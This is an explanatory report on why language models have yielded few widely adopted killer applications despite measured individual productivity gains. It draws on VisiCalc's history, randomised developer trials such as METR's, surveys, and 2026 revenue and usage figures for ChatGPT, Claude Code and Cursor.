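# Why language models have produced few widely visible killer applications despite large individual productivity gains

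## What is a killer application, and what is said to be missing?

A killer application, or killer app, is a product so useful that people adopt a new technology to get it. The standard example is VisiCalc, a 1979 spreadsheet program that people bought computers to run. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a great many people have started using large language models, and many of them report that the models make them much faster at work. Controlled studies confirm a good part of the gain. Yet few new mass-market products have followed beyond the chatbots and coding tools themselves, and since early 2025 programmers, economists and technology writers have argued about why.

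### VisiCalc and the tests the term implies

In the late 1970s, people who bought a small computer could find little to do with it because almost no commercial software existed. The first advertisement for the Apple II assumed that buyers could and would write their own programs, according to *The Useful Personal Computer* (2025), a history of the early machines.

In 1978 Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, watched an accounting lecturer fill a grid on the blackboard. Each time one figure changed, the lecturer had to erase and rewrite every number that depended on it. Accounting clerks did the same in paper ledgers, where one correction could take hours, according to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*. Bricklin wrote an electronic version, and his friend Bob Frankston turned it into a fast program for the Apple II. It went on sale as VisiCalc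 on 17 October 1979. Users typed numbers and formulas into a grid, and when they changed a number, the program recalculated everything that depended on it.

VisiCalc's first sales were modest, although the BBC describes it as becoming a sensation almost overnight. Jennings puts shipments at 1,293 copies by the end of October 1979 in *VisiCalc 1979*, a recollection from inside the program's publisher, Personal Software. The company was then the largest software company for five years running, ahead of Microsoft. A killer application can look small in its first weeks, which matters when judging the products of 2026.

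VisiCalc differed from an ordinary successful program partly because it spread well beyond enthusiasts, to accountants, managers and owners of small businesses. According to the summary of the Computer History Museum's (2004) oral history with Dan Fylstra, the program's publisher, VisiCalc led to the sale of tens of thousands of Apple IIs. That is a tiny number for a phone app but a large one for the personal computers of 1980, so "wide adoption" has to mean wide for the technology in question.

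VisiCalc also let a person with no programming skill sit at a desk and work out what would happen if sales fell by a tenth. This had been impossible or at least impractical before, though financial programs for large computers had existed for years. Jennings's main point is that people who typed formulas into VisiCalc were programming without noticing it. In HuffPost's *Steve*, Ben Rosen, then a technology analyst at Morgan Stanley, tells how the bank's computer department refused to buy an Apple II unless he could show that it did something the mainframes could not. Rosen opened a test version of VisiCalc, filled in a financial model, changed one cell and let the staff watch every other figure update. They approved the purchase. The co-creator of WordStar, a word processor released a year before VisiCalc, claimed that it was the first killer app, but WordStar improved on the better electric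 typewriters, whereas nothing else on the market did what VisiCalc did.

Many customers bought an Apple specifically to run VisiCalc, according to the Computer History Museum's *Software* exhibit. They had to buy the more expensive model because VisiCalc did not fit in the basic model's memory. Jennings remembers visiting Tandy, which made a competing computer, and seeing Apples on managers' desks for budgeting.

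This last test best distinguishes a killer application from a merely popular one, but people often drop it. Bill Gates once called Microsoft's web browser a killer app in an email. When questioned about the email in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, he said the phrase meant only a popular application. By that definition, ChatGPT would clearly qualify, leaving little to debate.

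### Language models, chatbots and coding agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text, largely by predicting what comes next, that can write, answer questions and produce computer code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Most people encounter LLMs through chatbots, products in which the user types a request and the LLM replies.

A coding agent is an LLM that can act on a programming project. With limited supervision, it opens and edits files, runs the code, reads the error messages and tries again until it has finished the task. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are the best known. *AI正在制造App过剩时代* (AppSo, 2026), a Chinese article on the glut of new apps, describes somebody typing one sentence to ask for a bookkeeping app, which the agent then writes, reviews, tests and publishes.

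The comparison with 1979 is awkward here because it is unclear whether the chatbot corresponds to VisiCalc or to the Apple II. If the LLM is the new technology, then the chatbot is the application that brought people to it, and the killer app has existed since 2022. If the chatbot is the new technology, then the killer app must be something else that people adopt chatbots in order to use. Much of the disagreement depends on this choice, which usage figures cannot settle.

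### Four quantities that the debate confuses

People who say that LLMs have or have not "made a difference to software" may mean the time a person saves on a task, the output that person produces, the number of products released to the public, or the number of people who use those products. One of these can rise a lot while another does not change.

Mira, an invented developer, makes small phone apps for amateur choirs. Mira works 1,500 hours a year, and each app takes 100 hours, 50 for writing code and 50 for deciding what to make, testing it, dealing with the app store and answering emails from singers. Mira therefore finishes and publishes 15 apps a year. Then a coding agent cuts the coding time from 50 hours to 10. An app now takes 60 hours, so Mira finishes 25 a year. Five of them duplicate older ones, and Mira publishes the other 20. The audience is still the same 3,000 singers, each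 of whom will use only one choir app.

| | Before | With the agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of coding per app | 50 | 10 | 5 times faster |
| Apps finished in a year | 15 | 25 | 1.67 times as many |
| Apps released in a year | 15 | 20 | 1.33 times as many |
| People using the apps | 3,000 | 3,000 | none |

Mira can truthfully say that coding has become five times faster, even though a critic who looks only at the singers can truthfully say that nothing has happened. The average new app has 150 users, down from 200, so each one looks like more of a failure than before.

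The example also has a limitation that the real statistics share. The singers may now have a better app than before, but a count of users would not show that. These columns would also leave out a program that Mira wrote for private use and never published. So flat usage is weak evidence that nobody benefits. It is much better evidence for the narrower claim that no new product has attracted many users, which is all that people need to show to say that a killer app is missing.

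Researchers measure task speed by timing people in experiments, output by counting code or finished work, and releases by counting app store listings. Measuring use requires data on downloads, installations or reviews. An argument that uses data on one of these quantities to support a claim about another needs to include the steps in between.

### How the question arose

In March 2025, a contributor to LessWrong, an internet forum where AI is a frequent topic, described the puzzle in the form that later writers kept returning to. Coding assistants had been on sale for about two years, and some programmers said they were working five or ten times faster. The contributor reasoned that if they were right, some part of the software industry should be producing five or ten times as much useful software, but could not find one that was.

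The post asked readers for concrete projects that would not exist without LLMs. It excluded most of the evidence that people usually offer: general enthusiasm, economic aggregates, counts of lines of code, layoffs, toy programs, and products that merely give an LLM a new interface. It also suggested an explanation that its author only half believed: programmers use the hours they save by generating code to untangle it, and most of the new programs are trivial and go unused. The author guessed that the true overall gain was 10 to 30%.

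Many of the programmers who replied described tenfold gains on a few kinds of task, such as short scripts or work in an unfamiliar language, and little gain on the rest of the job. Another respondent questioned whether a reader would notice even a large effect, since working at five times the speed for one year gives five years of ordinary progress, and the software of 2022 did not look very different from that of 2017. This is a fair objection to arguing from personal impressions, though it has less force against counts of what developers release.

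One sceptic replied that if people without training could really produce a working single-purpose app in one go, there should be a flood of simple, useful apps every couple of months, and that there was no such flood.

That remained the sceptics' strongest argument through the rest of 2025. In a widely read essay, the developer Mike Judge asked where the shovelware was, meaning the mass of low-quality programs that easier coding should have produced. The sceptics could also point to a trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools but afterwards believed the tools had cut their time by 20%. In March 2026 the research lab Answer.AI was still asking where all the AI apps were, and made its own count.

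By April 2026, TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, was referring in passing to "the flood of new software products, perhaps enhanced by AI" in a discussion of jobs. In May, researchers at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania published a study of app releases. According to AppSo's summary, the number of new iPhone apps each month had roughly doubled since early 2025, while downloads and ratings stayed almost flat. The 2025 prediction was therefore half right, because many simple apps appeared but their usefulness is still disputed.

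The essays of autumn 2026 therefore address a different question from the post of March 2025. In *AI is driving a boom in modestly successful software projects*, Goedecke (2026) accepts that many new programs are being released and examines how many have found users. Installation counts from about twenty software marketplaces show that modest successes have become more common, but very large ones have not.

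In *Where the New Ideas in AI Are Showing Up*, Brown (2026), a consultant, sorts what people build with AI into private copies of tools they used to pay for, free clones of existing products, and things they made because making them had become easy. Brown rarely sees anything new for a broad market, and much of what does look new is tooling for AI itself. Brown notes that this picture reflects one person's reading. The private copies are worth something to their owners but don't appear in any count of releases or users.

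Another complaint, easily confused with the question about new products, is that the software people already use has not become better. The LessWrong author raised it in 2025, noting that the AI companies' own products amounted to little more than a text box. Viticci's *Why Aren't AI Labs' Apps Better?* took it up again in October 2026, relaying the developer Ben Davis's question of why most of the big labs' apps are still poor if the models are so good. The complaint has some force, since the labs have the best models and every reason to use them. But it concerns quality, and a company could improve its app a great deal without producing a killer application, or produce one with a clumsy app.

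### The three answers in dispute

Some people think the benefits of LLMs are real but mostly small conveniences, such as drafting an email, finding a formula or explaining a letter from an insurer. Millions of people save a few minutes many times a week, and the total may be large, but they are doing things they already did, so no new product grows around these tasks. People who hold this view can accept every experiment that finds a gain in speed and still expect no killer application like VisiCalc.

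Others reply that chatbots and coding agents are already the killer applications. People came to LLMs for ChatGPT, just as they came to the Apple II for VisiCalc, and they didn't expect the spreadsheet to produce a killer application of its own. This view depends on counting the LLM as the technology and the chatbot as its application. Its proponents must also explain why the many new programs that coding agents made easier to write have added so little use.

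The remaining answer is that the killer applications are coming late. O'Reilly (2026), in *Where Are the “Killer Apps” of AI?*, likens today's chatbots to the web browsers of the 1990s, which mattered less than the sites that came after them. Economists who hold this view often cite Robert Solow's 1987 remark that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. People who expect a late arrival can agree about the present with those who see only conveniences. They disagree about the next several years, and a prediction of late arrival is hard to refute unless it includes a date.

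## How much do individuals gain from language models?

People who use an LLM on a single well-defined task usually get more done than people who work without one. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a review by Fruits and Stout in which most estimates of the gain fall between 15 and 50%. Most of those estimates are for chatbots and code-completion tools from 2022 to 2024, which are several generations old. Results from newer experiments vary more, and the best-known one found a productivity loss.

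Some researchers report time saved and others report increased output, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. A person who needs 40% less time for each task can finish 67% more tasks in a day. "Twice as fast" means 50% less time, or 100% more output.

### Experiments with chatbots and autocomplete, before 2025

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations, with incentives to do them well, and let a random half use ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time on average and wrote texts that were 18% higher in quality. The gap between weaker and stronger workers also narrowed, according to the published abstract, which is reproduced in *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal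 Revolution. Two weeks after the experiment, people who had used ChatGPT in it were twice as likely as the rest to report using it in their jobs.

Each of those tasks could be done without knowing a client's history or a colleague's half-finished draft. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied something closer to ordinary work. They followed 5,179 agents who gave technical support to business customers, some of whom got an LLM-based assistant earlier than others. *Experimenting with Generative AI* (2024) reports that productivity, measured mainly as problems resolved per hour, rose by 14%. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, reports that newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the most skilled gained little.

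Early AI tools for programmers were autocomplete tools, which suggest the next lines of code as the developer types. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write a basic web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, one of these tools, needed 56% less time. Cui and co-authors then ran three field experiments with Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with the tool completed about 26% more tasks, although 30 to 40% of the engineers never tried it.

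Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that both kinds of coding experiment have a weakness. Basic web servers probably appear many times in an LLM's training data, and writing one is unlike most of what programmers do all day. The field experiments use real work but count it in units that AI can inflate. Cui and co-authors counted pull requests, which are batches of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. A developer who splits the same work into smaller batches will submit more of them without achieving more.

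### METR's trial of 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR designed a trial to avoid both weaknesses. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that job. The developers completed 246 jobs, averaging two hours each. Because they had defined each job before the coin flip, writing longer code or splitting work into smaller batches could not count as extra output. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were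 leading models at the time.

The results contradicted everybody's forecast. The last column of the table applies each figure to a job that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% less time | 61 |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | 38% less time | 62 |
| The developers, before the work | 24% less time | 76 |
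| The developers, after the study | 20% less time | 80 |
| Measured | 19% more time | 119 |

The measurement is imprecise because there were only 16 developers, and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. Forecasts for individual jobs correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, but the developers got the direction of AI's effect wrong and still had it wrong after dozens of hours of practice.

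To find out where the time went, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its output, and slightly more with no visible activity. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to clean up its code.

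The researchers examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and used it where it did not help. They also knew their projects so well that AI could help them little. The projects were large and complicated, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors share.

This trial does not prove that AI slows programmers down in general, though sceptics often cite it as proof. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or on unfamiliar code, and someone building a new consumer app is usually in that position. So the trial is weak evidence about how fast people can make new products, but much stronger evidence that people misjudge their own speed.

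The tools were also improving during the trial. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, could accept having been slower with AI in February 2025 but found a slowdown a few months later much harder to believe, because the models had improved so much. The participant also held back important or daunting jobs to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. That habit later became the main obstacle to repeating the experiment.

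### The follow-up, and developers who refuse to work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer trusted its results. The 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, had contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. When they could use AI, the ten returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). The original trial had estimated that AI slowed developers down. The new estimates are speedups, but both confidence intervals include zero.

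The researchers distrusted the figures because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% told METR (2026) that they were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One withheld any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some developers away.

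A study can miss most of the gain if developers withhold a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take ten hours each by hand and nine and a half with AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 87.5, a saving of about 20%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the researchers measure a saving of 5%.

There is some sign of this in the tasks that did reach the experiment. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These estimates are still far below the fivefold and tenfold gains that some programmers report, though those programmers may be the ones who did not take part.

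METR concludes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. One problem was that some developers ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR's earlier finding of a 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025, and nobody has yet produced a figure of similar quality for the tools of late 2026.

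Individual gains from language models may be hard to measure. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* points out that comparisons with unaided people are disappearing because people no longer want to work unaided. It proposes comparing people who use one model with people who use the next. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a pilot of that design. Participants had eight working hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

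This kind of experiment helps measure progress between models, but it has no unaided group, so it cannot measure the total gain from using AI. It may also exaggerate the gain in ordinary work, because it needs tasks with a clear score, and AI companies train their models hardest on tasks that are easy to score.

### Experiments with coding agents in 2026

Anthropic ran the largest randomised trial of agents outside software companies, using its own agent, Claude Code. *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's economists gave 400 social scientists free access for two months and compared them with a control group over six months. The control group had 560 members, and the researchers chose in advance which outcomes to examine (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*). Scientists with free access started 14% more empirical projects.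 They submitted or posted 3.5% more papers, with a confidence interval from 6.4% fewer to 14.5% more, so the trial shows no clear effect on finished work. An automated grader, itself a Claude model, found no difference in quality.

Six months is a short time in academic publishing, and some of the extra projects may become papers later. The trial also measures the effect of being offered an agent, which is smaller than the effect of using one. In the group with free access, 42% used AI for data analysis, but so did 35% of the control group, who could buy the same tools. A 14% difference in new projects is quite large for a 7-point difference in use.

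Another 248 scientists already used coding agents when the trial began. They started 24% more projects and posted 27% more papers than the scientists who did not. The agents may not have caused the difference, because people who adopt new tools early may have been more productive to begin with. The same problem weakens other comparisons between users and non-users, which make up much of the evidence that AI companies and their customers publish.

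Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers as the company introduced Claude Code and a similar agent from GitHub in early 2026. She estimates that engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The increase lasted through the four months she studied, so it was more than early enthusiasm. But engineers were not randomly assigned to use the agents, and the estimate depends on how well she could reconstruct what adopters would have done without them.

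The 2026 figure from Microsoft falls inside the old range of 15 to 50%, even though agents can do far more than autocomplete could. Other researchers find much larger increases in raw coding activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, for instance, estimate that GitHub developers saved nearly three times as many code changes once they used every type of tool. The old range is therefore still a rough guide to how much more accepted work a person produces, but it is far too low as an estimate of how fast an agent can write code.

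### Why people misjudge their own gains

To say how much time AI saved them, people have to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. Time saved is also easier to notice than time lost later. A developer who generates a script in two minutes feels the speed immediately, but may never learn that a colleague spent an hour the next month tracking down a fault in it. Work with AI can also be less tiring, and people can easily mistake less effort for less time. Some developers in the 2025 trial said AI made the work easier, although Becker and colleagues were unsure whether this contributed to the slowdown.

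Self-reported gains also depend on the wording of the question. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the phrasing. One version of the value question asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement.

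Even the lower answers are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts were presumably more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The researchers also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of the seven had published work that the researchers could inspect, and the researchers were confident that both claims were exaggerated.

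On the other hand, people behave as if the gains matter to them. After free access ended in the social science trial, 31% of the scientists who had received it paid for the subscription, compared with 14% of the control group. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. These choices are compatible with a modest gain in output if the tools also make work more pleasant. Some of the developers who turned down METR's $50 an hour may have cared about comfort as much as speed.

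### Why the less experienced usually gain most

In most of the early experiments, weaker and newer workers gained more than strong ones. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found a likely reason in the support conversations, where less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones. The assistant seems to have passed on the habits of the best workers, who therefore had little to learn from it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found evidence that AI can disrupt the working routines of top performers. The veterans in METR's study also lost the most time on the tasks they knew best.

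This pattern may not last. An agent that works alone for hours needs someone who can specify a task well and notice when the result is wrong, and experienced people have these skills. The post on uplift studies argues, without data, that AI now widens the differences between workers. In METR's survey, people with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains, but the survey cannot show whether practice made the tools more useful or people who found them useful kept practising.

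Using AI may also leave beginners with weaker skills. In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a randomised trial with 52 developers, those with AI assistance scored lower on a comprehension test, except for those who asked the AI to explain things instead of handing the work over to it.

Whether these gains lead to killer applications depends partly on who gets them. A tool that helps a new support agent work more like a good one produces more competent work of a kind that already exists. A large gain for amateurs could still matter a great deal if it lets people with good ideas and no training build their own software. None of the experiments above tested that, because they all recruited people who already did the job in question.

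### From a chosen task to a working week

Experimenters pick tasks that suit AI, or let participants pick the tasks, but a working week also includes much that AI does not speed up, as Mira's work on choir apps does. If AI makes a share *s* of the week's work *k* times as fast, the person can do the whole week's work 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*) times as fast.

Somebody whose overall gain is small could still report a much larger one in good faith. Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week, four of them writing small scripts, and AI lets the analyst write scripts ten times faster. If the analyst writes the same scripts as before, the week's work takes 36.4 hours, a gain of only 1.1 times. But now that scripts take less time, the analyst may keep spending four hours on them and write ten times as many. That week's work would have taken 76 hours without AI (36 plus 40), so the analyst can truthfully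 claim to work 1.9 times as fast.

The real benefit is between 1.1 and 1.9, depending on how much the extra scripts are worth. They must be worth less than the 36 extra hours it would take to write them by hand, because otherwise the analyst would have found time for at least some of them before. METR gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive data dashboard that the project hardly needs, because AI makes it quick. Extra work of this kind is probably a large part of why respondents reported three times the speed but at most twice the value.

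Estimated time savings over the whole week are accordingly small. In a 2024 study of eleven occupations in Denmark, chatbot users reported saving about 2.8% of their working hours, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025). That is a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. The estimate predates agents, and because it is self-reported, it could easily be too high.

### Whether anyone wanted the extra output

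In nearly all of these experiments, somebody had already asked for the work. Noy and Zhang commissioned and paid for the texts, the support agents had customers waiting, and METR's developers worked through lists of problems that their projects needed to solve. The experiments therefore measure speed cleanly, but they cannot show whether anyone would have wanted more work. Counts of accepted code do not show this either. Savelieva acknowledges that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers, and Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that companies whose engineers wrote more code with agents did not complete significantly more projects.

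The social science trial was the closest to an open-ended test because the scientists chose their own projects. With AI, they started more work but did not clearly produce more results. Even a longer trial of the same kind would have little chance of detecting a killer application, because such successes are rare. Suppose one new product in 10,000 wins a mass audience and AI doubles the odds. If 400 people launch a product with AI and 400 launch one without it, the expected number of hits is 0.08 with AI and 0.04 without. About nine in ten such trials would end with no hit in either group, and the researchers would report no difference.

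## Are ChatGPT and coding agents already killer applications?

A trial would probably miss a success as rare as VisiCalc, but such a success would show up in the market, and some people think two already have. In December 2025 a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote in *AI in 2026* that there were "two killer apps in AI, coding and ChatGPT", and expected each to approach or pass $10 billion in yearly revenue. Sequoia invests in AI companies, so it gains when others believe this. But the article also includes facts less favourable to AI investors. End users were paying only tens of billions of dollars a year for AI, while companies planned to spend trillions on data centres and energy over five years, and large firms were struggling to build their own AI tools.

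### Users and revenue

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's September 2026 developer conference. In October, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). ChatGPT's lead is larger than these totals suggest, because Gemini's monthly count includes people who open the app only once a month, most of whom a weekly count would leave out. Neither count separates people who ask a single question from people who work with the chatbot all day.

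Coding agents have far fewer users than ChatGPT. OpenAI's agent, Codex, had more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About a fifth were office workers other than developers, and that group was growing more than three times as fast. By late September, according to Sina, over 35 million people a week were using either Codex or ChatGPT Work, a related product for office tasks. That is about 3% of ChatGPT's audience.

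Revenue is a better measure of demand than user counts, but AI companies usually announce a run rate instead of the revenue they have booked. A run rate is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve (Willison, 2026). Anthropic annualizes 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, then adds the two, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A fast-growing company's run rate is far above its actual revenue. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October, but the company had booked only $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year.

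The Claude Code figure in the table below comes from Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1*. The Cursor figures come from the news site Silicon Canals, which warns that they are unaudited estimates. The Wall Street Journal reported the OpenAI figure, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

| | Date | Run rate |
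|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all products | End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| | April 2026 | $30 billion |
| | May 2026 | $47 billion |
| | End of October 2026 | $81 billion |
| Claude Code alone | February 2026 | $2.5 billion |
| Cursor | January 2025 | $0.1 billion |
| | February 2026 | $2 billion |
| | June 2026 | $4 billion |
| OpenAI, all products | End of November 2026 | $50 billion |

The totals for Anthropic and OpenAI are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through its partners in full. A $70 billion figure for OpenAI that circulated in September counted sales the same way, according to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). The rows also overlap, because Cursor's users can choose Claude as their model, so some of the money they pay Cursor goes to Anthropic and appears twice.

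Even with these caveats, coding tools have grown very quickly. Cursor's revenue run rate rose fortyfold in 17 months. In August 2026 SpaceX completed its purchase of the company (The Next Web, *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*) for about 15 times the June run rate.

Anthropic does not publish a full split between coding and other work. Claude Code's run rate doubled between the start of January and February, so it began the year at about $1.25 billion, a seventh of the company's total. That share understates the importance of programming, since many developers use Claude through other tools. The website Amplifying reports more recent evidence from the prospectus that Anthropic published in October, before selling shares to the public. In the third quarter of 2026, people with company accounts who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of those who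 did use it spent about 20 times as much, or roughly $1,500. As Amplifying points out, this compares an extreme group with an average, so it doesn't show what a typical developer spends.

Strong sales are weaker evidence that a product is useful if it is sold below cost, as Anthropic's products were until recently. In the last quarter of 2025, the company took in about 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, as Tully (2026) calculates from the prospectus in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. By the second quarter of 2026, it was taking in more than two dollars. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit that quarter, of $974 million, although ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports another net loss in the third. Anthropic's customers therefore now pay more than their computing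 costs, but this may not be true of OpenAI's users, many more of whom pay nothing.

More than 11,900 Anthropic customers pay at least $100,000 a year, up from about 950 a year earlier, but the five largest brought in about a quarter of its revenue, some $8 billion, in the nine months to September, according to Dina. Selling mainly to businesses does not count against Claude as a killer application, since the early buyers of VisiCalc were mostly businesses too, but it is a different kind of success from ChatGPT's.

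### What stands below the general assistants

Sequoia's article also mentioned nearly a dozen startups on their way to more than $100 million in revenue, about a hundredth of what Sequoia expected coding or ChatGPT to reach.

Moore (2026), in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, ranks the 50 most visited AI websites and the 50 AI phone apps with the most monthly users for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The October 2026 edition included only 11 new products, the fewest in any of the seven editions since September 2023. The firm looks for new consumer companies to fund, so it would presumably prefer a list with more newcomers.

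Even that number may overstate the newcomers' success, because Moore left out products designed mainly for sexual content, which earlier editions had included, and this freed places for other products. Moore adds that demand for the excluded products has not necessarily fallen. The list therefore omits at least one popular kind of specialised AI product, which weakens it as evidence that people want only general assistants.

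ChatGPT tops the list. In August it had about twice as many web visits as Gemini and six times as many as Claude. On phones it had 2.5 times Gemini's monthly users and 14 times Claude's. Claude is a clear third, having overtaken DeepSeek and Perplexity. Moore uses outside traffic estimates, which do not fully match the companies' own totals, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

Nearly half of US consumers report using AI, and a quarter use it daily, but only 4.5% of consumers, or about one user in ten, were paying for a personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August. That figure leaves out people whose employers pay, and a free product can still be worth a lot to its users. Among people who spend money on AI products, the top tenth account for about half of the spending. These heavy spenders mostly buy tools for coding, office work and creative work.

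Moore's ranking by spending contains dozens of companies that do not appear in the rankings by traffic, including makers of desktop programs and of agents that work inside messaging apps. A product can evidently earn good money from a small, devoted group of users, so traffic rankings alone make the market below the assistants look emptier than it is. But a tool that a few people pay a lot for is hardly a mass-market product.

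Moore attributes the shallow market partly to how AI companies charge. Nearly all their revenue comes from subscriptions and usage fees, whereas earlier consumer products were free to use because they earned money from advertising or a share of sales. Moore expects free personal assistants to reach the people who do not pay now. As an investor, however, Moore has good reason to describe a shallow market as an opportunity. The spending data are equally consistent with most people already having as much AI as they want.

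### O'Reilly's reply

O'Reilly, whose company publishes programming manuals, thinks that people who call ChatGPT the killer application are repeating a mistake from 1993. His company had just launched the first commercial website and was demonstrating it at a trade show. Visitors could not believe that clicking a link fetched a document from a computer thousands of miles away. They also did not distinguish the browser from the pages it displayed, and many concluded that the browser was the web's killer application.

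For several years afterwards, the industry focused on whether Netscape or Microsoft would own the browser. Microsoft won, but this mattered much less than anyone had expected, because most of the value went to companies such as Amazon and Google that built services on top. O'Reilly recalls a friend who bought her first computer to shop on Amazon. He sees the current contest between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as another browser war.

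O'Reilly compares coding agents to BASIC in the 1970s. Programmers had been writing in assembly language, specifying each movement of data inside the processor. BASIC let them write something closer to ordinary instructions, which O'Reilly remembers as just as exciting as generating code with an LLM is now. Bricklin wrote the first version of VisiCalc in BASIC, but people bought computers for the spreadsheet, not for the language that had made it easier to invent. O'Reilly therefore calls coding agents "plumbing", which has to be in place before anyone can build the important things.

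O'Reilly also has a commercial interest in the answer. His company has for decades taught people to build on new platforms, and it will have more to teach if the best products are still to come. He is tentative about his view, and accepts that ChatGPT or Claude Code may turn out to have been the killer application, or that a personal agent may become it.

OpenAI's own plans give him some support. In *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), its conference summary, OpenAI invites outside developers to put their products inside ChatGPT, where they can reach all 1.2 billion users. This presents ChatGPT as a platform and also lets OpenAI stay between developers and their customers, which Netscape never managed with Amazon.

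The main weakness of the comparison with the browser is that a browser is useless without websites, whereas a chatbot can write a letter or explain a contract without anyone having built anything on top of it. So a chatbot is partly a browser and partly the service that people wanted a browser for. The large revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic do not refute O'Reilly, because he accepts that Netscape made money for a while. But hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, which suggests that they already find it useful on its own.

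### Both sides against the definition

VisiCalc spread beyond enthusiasts, made possible something that had been impractical, and led people to buy a computer to use it. ChatGPT clearly meets the first two criteria, and it meets the third if the technology people adopted to use it is taken to be the LLM rather than the computer. OpenAI had been selling programmers access to LLMs since 2020, but hardly anyone else took notice until ChatGPT let them use one by typing messages.

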